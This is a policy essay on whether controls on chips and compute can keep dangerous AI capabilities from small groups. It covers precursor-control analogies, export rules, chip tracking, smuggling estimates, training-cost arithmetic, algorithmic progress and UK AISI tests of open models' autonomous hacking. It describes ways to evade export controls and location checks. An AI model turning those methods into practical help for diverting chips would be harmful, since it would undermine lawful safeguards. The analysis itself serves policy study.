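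The recovery happened in large part because producers switched to other chemicals. As the United States tightened its controls on the precursor ephedrine in the 1990s, producers turned to pseudoephedrine, a closely related chemical found in many cold remedies. The United States and Mexico later restricted that too, and by the early 2010s most of the Mexican methamphetamine that American authorities analysed was made from a different starting chemical. Each restriction hindered producers, but the drug stayed on the market. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* cites American controls on other precursors, in 1989 and 2006, that affected the availability of cocaine, also only temporarily.

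Controls on buyers had a different effect from controls on wholesalers. Some American states required a prescription for cold medicines containing the precursor. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker conclude that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no evidence that the drug's price changed. They think use is unlikely to fall much, because production may move to another state. These laws stopped many small producers, but their customers could then buy from large ones.

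*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of Czech precursor rules, provides similar evidence. Small-scale producers dominated the Czech market before the rules took effect. Afterwards, organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved, and data on arrests and poisonings did not clearly show that the market had shrunk. The study does not firmly attribute these changes to the rules, and organised crime might have grown anyway.

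The economist D'Este is more positive about limits on over-the-counter sales in the United States. His analysis suggests that they limited the epidemic and reduced related crime. Closing a neighbourhood laboratory could reduce local crime even if the drug's price did not change, so his findings conflict with the prescription studies less than they seem to. They do make it too simple to say that precursor controls failed.

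For AI misuse, the displacement of small producers matters more than the recovery in price. A control can be very good at stopping small groups from making something but still achieve little if a larger producer will supply them, as a company does when it publishes a capable model.

### What makes a control last

The three cases differ on nearly all the tests of a chokepoint, and also in how quickly a new supplier can replace one the authorities have closed.

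| | Fissile material | Chemical and explosives precursors | Methamphetamine precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user do without it? | No | Often, by choosing another weapon or ingredient | Often, by switching precursor or buying the finished drug |
| Lawful private demand | Almost none | Very large | Large |
| Does the amount needed stay the same? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Time for a new supplier to appear | Many years, with a state's resources | Short | Months |
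| Result | No known non-state weapon | Harder to buy unnoticed, but still obtainable | Large effects that faded within eighteen months |

The action of 1995 was so disruptive because supply was concentrated in two companies, but that concentration did not make the disruption last. The two companies had dominated the trade because they were convenient, and others could sell the same goods or something similar. A new supplier of fissile material, by contrast, needs an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The initial disruption a government can cause therefore depends on how concentrated supply is, while its duration depends on how hard it is for new suppliers to enter the business.

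The comparison with drugs may understate how well controls would work against terrorists, because drug traffickers have repeat customers. Those sales give traffickers a strong reason to rebuild a broken supply chain, but hardly anyone would rebuild one for a terrorist cell that buys once. A control that lasts only a few months could also stop a plot if its members lose patience or attract attention while they wait.

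AI differs from both cases because its lawful customers already pay for the substitutes. Companies compete to make models cheaper and easier to run for these customers, and small groups benefit too. Pan and Cheng argue that a system based on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough for AI, since capable open models now run on local hardware. Their argument is weaker for closed models and for training new models.

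The most advanced chips are like fissile material in that it is hard to become a supplier. A company would need many years and a great deal of money to replace TSMC or ASML, so a restriction on chips should not collapse in four months as the methamphetamine controls did. But a government can refuse almost every request for plutonium because hardly any private buyer has a lawful use for it. Millions of people and companies have lawful uses for computing power, so a government restricting chips has to decide which buyers to refuse.

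## Controlling chips to limit who can train a model

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and most of the buyers it refuses are Chinese companies. It aims to keep a rival state from training frontier models, so it wrote the rules with little attention to criminals or terrorists. The controls affect small groups mostly through their effect on which models Chinese companies train and publish.

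### From lithography machines to data centres

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them with ASML's lithography machines and tools from a few other suppliers, such as Tokyo Electron in Japan. Other firms build the chips into servers, which cloud companies put in data centres and rent out. An amendment put before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) states that the United States and its allies have the advantage in advanced chips and in the equipment and software needed to make them. American export law also covers certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology, so the U.S. government can restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells.

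Nvidia faces growing competition in chip design. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, reached the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Broadcom, so a control on manufacturing would affect both. Supply is much less concentrated further along the chain, where there are many server makers, resellers and cloud companies.

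| Stage | Dominant firms | American controls in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML, Tokyo Electron and a few others | Restrictions on sales to China; the Match Act would tighten them but is not yet law |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Licences for advanced chips that Chinese companies design, tightened in November |
| Chip sales | Nvidia and a few other designers | Licences for China and other embargoed countries, and for five more countries since November |
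| Data centres | Many cloud companies | Licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, but only outside the United States |
| Chips already sold | Many owners | No general duty to track them; the Chip Security Act would create one but is not yet law |

Chipmaking tools give a government some influence even after they are sold, because they need maintenance. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an earlier version of the Match Act would have barred companies like ASML from servicing certain machines. The current version requires them to get American permission instead.

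The main worry at the factory is that a Chinese company will order AI chips but claim they are for something else. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November left fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Chris McGuire, a former American technology official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, says that Chinese companies now need a licence even for many advanced phone chips, and that they had already made millions of chips illicitly at TSMC.

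Rules on sales have changed more often. The Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case, although Nvidia has since stopped selling them there. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. The bureau chose these countries because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

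The same rule restricts renting out computing power. An overseas data centre needs a licence if it gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

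### Tracking chips and locking them

Export licences control the initial sale of a chip, but the buyer can later resell it or ship it to another country. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of checking for this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee version of March 2026, which allows several methods and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which still had to pass. The requirement might therefore not apply until late 2027.

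One method estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a trusted server gets its answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

An owner can delay the chip's response to make it seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai therefore couldn't pass for one near a server in Kuala Lumpur. But the test assumes that the right chip is responding. If someone copied the chip's secret identification key to a machine in Malaysia, that machine might respond in its place.

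CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares signal timing with physical inspections, video inspections and other ways of finding chips. Only signal timing and physical inspections met its standards for security and accuracy. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results, and warn that location checks have serious shortcomings. Rehman adds that inspections need to be random or at short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrive.

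The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. Its trade association called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it later announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. This makes the industry's technical objection less convincing, although a chip's owner may still be able to falsify the location the software reports.

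Location checks can't turn off a diverted chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. Sastry and colleagues also discuss limiting how fast chips exchange data with one another, which could prevent people from combining them into a large training cluster while leaving small clusters usable.

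These locks are much less mature than location checks. In the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim warns that policymakers put too much faith in hardware and points out that the iPhone's security took years to develop. The locks would be more reliable on chips that a trustworthy cloud company keeps and rents out over the internet, because customers couldn't open the chips and tamper with them. However, such a company can already cut off a customer without a special chip.

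These measures would do little about a gang that rents eight chips in an approved data centre. A location check would show that the chips are where they should be, but not what the gang is doing with them. Operating licences could affect the gang only if they covered the small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues would exempt.

### What $1 million can train

The amount of training compute a group can buy depends on its budget, the rental price, the chip's speed and how much of that speed its software can use:

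FLOP = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Training software might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 400,000 chip-hours, or about 5.7 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 900 times as many.

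Rental prices vary between providers and over time, but the gap stays large at any plausible price:

| Price per H100-hour | Training compute for $1 million | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 9.5 × 10^23 | About 1/530 |
| $2.50 | 5.7 × 10^23 | About 1/880 |
| $4.00 | 3.6 × 10^23 | About 1/1,400 |

At the middle price, a group with $3 million could afford about 1/290 of Grok 4's training compute. These figures are generous because they assume the group spends everything on one successful run. In practice, it would also have to pay for data, staff and failed attempts, and inexperienced engineers might achieve much less than 40% utilisation.

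Still, 5.7 × 10^23 operations is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on about 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This estimate assumes that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token in the training text. Such a model would be about the size of Chinchilla, a leading research model that DeepMind described in 2022. Methods have improved since then, so a new model trained with the same amount of compute could be better than Chinchilla.

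A group could do this in a month with about 560 H100s, which is fewer than the November rule lets Chinese companies rent without a licence. Most small groups aren't companies headquartered in an embargoed country, so the rule wouldn't apply to them. The price of training keeps them from training frontier models, and export controls add very little to it.

### How well the controls hold against large developers

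Chinese AI companies have money and engineers but need far more chips than they can legally buy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the world's, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Much of it comes from smuggling and renting chips abroad.

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used government, trade and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*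 (2026).

Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. It isn't proof, because countries can record the same trade differently.

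Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smuggling by all routes had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor" and says the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But court cases cover only the diversion that investigators caught, and Nvidia profits from the sales in question. Epoch's median estimate amounts to about 3% of the world's AI compute, which matches what xAI had at the time and is enough for one large developer to train a frontier model.

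China probably gets more AI compute by renting chips than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide two-fifths of the country's AI compute. Until November 2026, many companies thought these rentals were legal. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included renting out their computing power. The Commerce Department now maintains that the rule always covered rentals (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

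It is too early to know whether the new rule will stop the renting. McGuire thinks it closes real loopholes but points out that it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies could move their work from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. He also expects smugglers to switch to countries that don't yet need licences, much as methamphetamine producers switched to other chemicals.

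The best evidence that the controls do hurt comes from the chief executive of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips that year for all its customers, so DeepSeek's request would have taken more than a quarter of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years.

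The published figures for Huawei's capacity make Liang's complaint of a chip shortage plausible. An executive might exaggerate a shortage to explain slow progress to investors, but Liang was not trying to persuade Washington that its policy worked. His remarks are also compatible with the smuggling estimates, because controls can leave some companies badly short of chips while others get enough through smugglers or foreign data centres.

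Moonshot may be one of the companies that got enough chips despite the controls. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through clusters in Thailand to build Kimi K3. If his allegation is true, the controls failed to stop Moonshot from building a very capable model whose weights anyone can now download.

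### How chip controls reach small groups

Chip controls can help keep a capability from small groups by stopping or delaying a company that would otherwise publish the weights of a model that has it. This works only if the company needs the restricted chips and has no adequate substitute. If the company can't train the model, small groups have no weights to download, and a one-year delay in training delays their access by a year.

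Chinese companies fit this description better than most, because several of them publish their best models. A restriction aimed at China's government can therefore also delay a criminal gang in Europe from getting more capable models. Transformer makes a version of this argument, citing the spread of dangerous capabilities to non-state actors as a reason for tighter chip controls.

The benefit of export controls on China depends on who else releases similar models. Suppose that, without controls, a Chinese company would release a model with some dangerous ability in January, and an American company would release an equally capable one in April. If controls delay the Chinese model by twelve months, small groups still get the ability in April, only three months later than they otherwise would have, because the controls don't affect the American release.

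Chinese developers can also make up for some of the compute they lack through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Kratsios says Moonshot did this with Anthropic's Fable 5. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineering, so it is hard to say how much weaker the model would have been with fewer chips.

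A shortage of chips could even encourage a company to publish its model's weights. If it lacks the computing power to serve millions of customers, it can release the weights and let other firms run the model, which still earns it a reputation and users. This is only a possible motive, but it means that controls that slow training don't necessarily make a developer keep its weights private.

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. If Huawei eventually makes enough good chips, Washington will lose most of its influence over what Chinese companies train and publish. Liang's estimate suggests that this is at least several years away. Chip controls can therefore at best delay small groups' access to open-weight models, and the delay helps only if people use it to strengthen their defences.

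### Fine-tuning and decentralised training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on examples of a particular task. Whoever built the original model has already paid for most of the compute. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of text, or about 75 million words, takes roughly 4 × 10^19 operations. On the assumptions used above, this requires about 30 H100-hours and costs about $75.

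The actual cost would be higher, because a fine-tuner needs several chips at once to hold the model in memory and will probably make a few attempts. Methods such as low-rank adaptation reduce the memory needed by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. Even at a hundred times the price, fine-tuning would be well within a small group's budget. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune open-weight models, and no chip control comes close to preventing it.

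Fine-tuning can bring out or sharpen abilities a model already has much more easily than it can turn a weak model into a frontier one, and a group would still need good examples of whatever it wanted the model to learn. The original model's ability therefore still matters a great deal, and so does who can train and publish it.

Decentralised training spreads one training run across computers in many places. Normally, the chips in a run exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in the same building. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In experiments on small models, this reduced communication by a factor of about 500.

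Others have since used similar methods on a larger scale. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. In 2026, contributors trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took nearly 5 × 10^23 operations by the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, or about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Decentralised training works, but these runs are still far smaller than frontier training runs.

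Spreading training across many locations also doesn't make the computation cheaper. A group with $1 million gets no more operations from chips in twenty cities than from chips in one city, and may lose some to slower connections. To train a bigger model, it would have to persuade other people to contribute their machines, or steal the computing power. Theft on that scale is hard to hide. Heim writes that victims of cryptocurrency-mining malware noticed their computers slowing down, and that data centres already watch for unexplained work.

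The method is more useful to an organisation that can afford thousands of chips but wants to avoid a large, visible cluster. The November rule partly covers this case, because it counts chips in linked data centres together when they share work as a single system. The rule would be harder to enforce against a run spread over hundreds of small sites with different owners, none of whom rents out enough compute to need a licence.

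## How quickly a fixed capability becomes cheap

Better chips and algorithms make a training run cheaper, but spreading it over many sites doesn't. A group with $1 million can buy roughly 1/900 of the compute xAI used for Grok 4, and the same money will go further each year. How soon the group could afford to train a model as good as Grok 4 depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and the main estimates of that rate differ twentyfold. The group may not have to wait that long, because other developers publish comparable models within months.

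### More actors and better models

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to two causes. First, the number of operations that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Second, algorithms improved and needed fewer operations to get the same result. In image recognition, the compute required halved every nine months.

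Pilz and colleagues combine the two into compute efficiency, which is how much performance a given spending on training compute buys:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and each actor gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

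Suppose a dangerous ability takes $100 million of training compute today, and compute efficiency rises sixfold a year. A company with $17 million could train a model with that ability next year, and one with $2.8 million could do so the year after. By then, a company that still spends $100 million could train a model that would cost $3.6 billion today.

The largest investors therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others follow. This gives governments a reason to watch the largest investors closely, and Pilz and colleagues want those companies to test their models for such capabilities and share the results. These companies also keep raising their spending. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, so a group with a constant budget falls further behind the frontier even as its own models improve.

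The leaders' stronger models may help to defend software, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers too heavily for a similar defence to work. They also point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered. If there is a similar ceiling on how much a model can help someone make a pathogen, a small group whose model reaches it would get nearly as much help as the leaders' models could give.

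### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

In the best-known estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and others found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Bengio and colleagues give a similar estimate of two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. But the threefold figure covers only pre-training, the main stage of training. Developers have since made large gains in the later stages, especially by training models to reason before they answer.

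Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about six. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. They then assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168 across three generations of its Llama models. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed C therefore falls each year by a factor of

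e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A small error in k changes this answer greatly because k is in the exponent, and the estimate of k uses only twelve models. The first two generations of Llama give yearly factors of five and four, but the third gives twenty. The full range is from one, meaning no progress, to fifty.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest figures. It tracks the least compute anyone used between 2023 and 2025 to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year for the typical score and nearly 60-fold per year in a weighted average. Across individual scores, the yearly reduction ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The researcher's overall estimate is a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% chance that the true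 figure is between 2 and 200.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The MIRI analysis measures catching up with a level that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because followers know it is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were made by distillation, whereas MIRI included them. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a small group that wants to reproduce an existing ability, because the group does not have to work from scratch.

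The rate is probably too high, though. If the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, an ordinary successor looks like a breakthrough. At one of the scores, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, a larger drop than a week of better algorithms could explain. Newer models also score higher partly because they generate more text before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Developers may also have tuned the newer models to the tests.

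Small developers may also gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and could account for less than a hundredfold gain in training efficiency at small scales, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. Much of the difference appears only in large training runs and comes from a few major design changes, above all the adoption of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. If progress depends on rare changes like that, a smooth yearly rate is a poor guide to the next two or three years.

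This matters less than it might seem for a group with $1 million, which can buy tens of millions of times as many operations as the small scales in question (around 10^15 or 10^16). Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives an even lower rate of about 1.6 a year, but it holds data and model size constant, and a real developer can improve both.

### How long the shortfall lasts

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a shortfall of G closes after

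years = ln G ÷ ln r

For the 900-fold gap between $1 million of compute and Grok 4, the estimates give:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Better algorithms alone | If chips also double in value every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 6.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, typical score | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
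| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, better algorithms alone would close the gap sometime between early 2027 and late 2031. A group with $3 million would close it a year sooner at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and about three months sooner at the fastest.

These dates may still be too late, because they are based on the compute Grok 4 used, which may be more than a model that good needed. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about 1/86 of Grok 4's total. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, that much compute costs about $10 million, ten times what a group with $1 million could afford. That gap would close in about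 two years at the slowest rate in the table and about seven months at the fastest.

That comparison has weaknesses too. Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, and the two scores are well within each other's margin of error. Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models. The $10 million covers only the compute for one successful run. Leading developers keep some of their methods secret, so outsiders don't get every improvement as soon as somebody discovers it.

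But a group that would settle for a model below the frontier may already be able to pay for the compute. MIRI compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba: Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Training the newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, or $1.4 million at the same hourly price. A newcomer would have to spend more than that, because Alibaba had skilled engineers and its own larger models to draw on.

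Falling compute requirements are a problem for rules based on a compute threshold. Take an ability that requires 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked American order on cloud customers. If the requirement fell threefold a year, after two years it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $20 million. If it fell sixtyfold a year, it would be 2.8 × 10^22, which would cost about $50,000. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the same range and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that people would eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters nobody monitors. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

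Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research that makes training more efficient if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. He admits that such a restriction would be hard to enforce, since researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Enforcement would be even harder if AI systems did the research.

### Waiting for someone else to publish

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights, so in January 2026 anyone who wanted a model at that level could download one instead of training it. Since that month, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The gap has averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier calculated a gap of three months and 7 points, so open models do not seem to be steadily catching up.

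Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that the gap between leading and open-weight models moves in cycles. A leading company makes an advance, its competitors work out how, and open-weight developers then copy it. OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, kept its lead over open models for 8.5 months. When models became good enough to do long computer tasks on their own, Moonshot took 4.8 months to overtake Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and the Chinese company Z.ai took 6 months to overtake OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues see the catch-up time halving with each era, but they have only three eras to go on, and the result depends on which model they treat as the start of each.

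Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. A developer can train a model on problems similar to the public questions, or on the questions themselves if it fails to filter them out of the training data. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind the frontier on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions.

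The figure from private tests may be somewhat too long, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Even ten months is much shorter than the time most small groups would need to afford their own training run, and waiting costs them nothing.

### How far open models lag in cyberattacks

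The lag in a dangerous skill may be longer or shorter than the average across many skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag in hacking ability. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

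The first part had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited people with one to three years' experience, 19 suited those with three to ten years, and 8 called for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

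The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

On the long attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the best models at cyber tasks. The headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far behind V4-Pro was on this attack. In AISI's earlier tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

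The open models were also cheaper to run:

| Model | A 100-million-token run on the simulated network |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. A group with $1,000 could still afford hundreds of runs with V4-Pro. Repeated runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if the task includes a step the model can't do.

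AISI cautions that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well there might fail against a well-protected company. AISI gives the long attacks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. The tests did not measure capabilities in biology.

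These results also don't show how soon open models will match the closed models of April 2026, when AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best open-weight models have already improved since the study. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the simulated attack in one run out of ten.

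Defenders who use the best closed models have roughly the length of the lag to prepare before attackers can download something similar. The lag shrinks if any capable developer publishes sooner, and the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers who could. Many companies can afford a $10 million training run that a gang cannot. A limit on training would have to stop every such company willing to publish its model, years before any gang could pay for the run itself.

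## Controlling the compute needed to run a model

A group that has downloaded or stolen a model still needs chips to run it. Governments could try to withhold those chips even after losing control of the model file. How well that would work depends on the model's size and how much the group wants it to do.

### Memory and computation

A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in the chips' fast memory. The space they take up is

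memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) measured the downloaded file at slightly more, 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 49 cards. A model with 40 billion parameters needs only 20 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on one card.

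Once the weights are in memory, the chips produce an answer one token at a time. Each token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. Kimi K3 has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active, according to NVIDIA. That makes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, 2.6 times as many as for a 40-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters. But Kimi K3 needs at least 70 times as much memory as the smaller model, because the next token may need different experts. Memory is therefore the main obstacle to running the largest models on home computers.

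A patient user can get around even that by keeping the weights on an ordinary drive and reading in the active ones as needed. At 4 bits each, 104 billion active parameters take up 52 gigabytes, which must be read for every token. A drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds per token, or nearly an hour and a half for a 1,000-token answer. That is too slow for most purposes, but someone who wants one good answer might wait.

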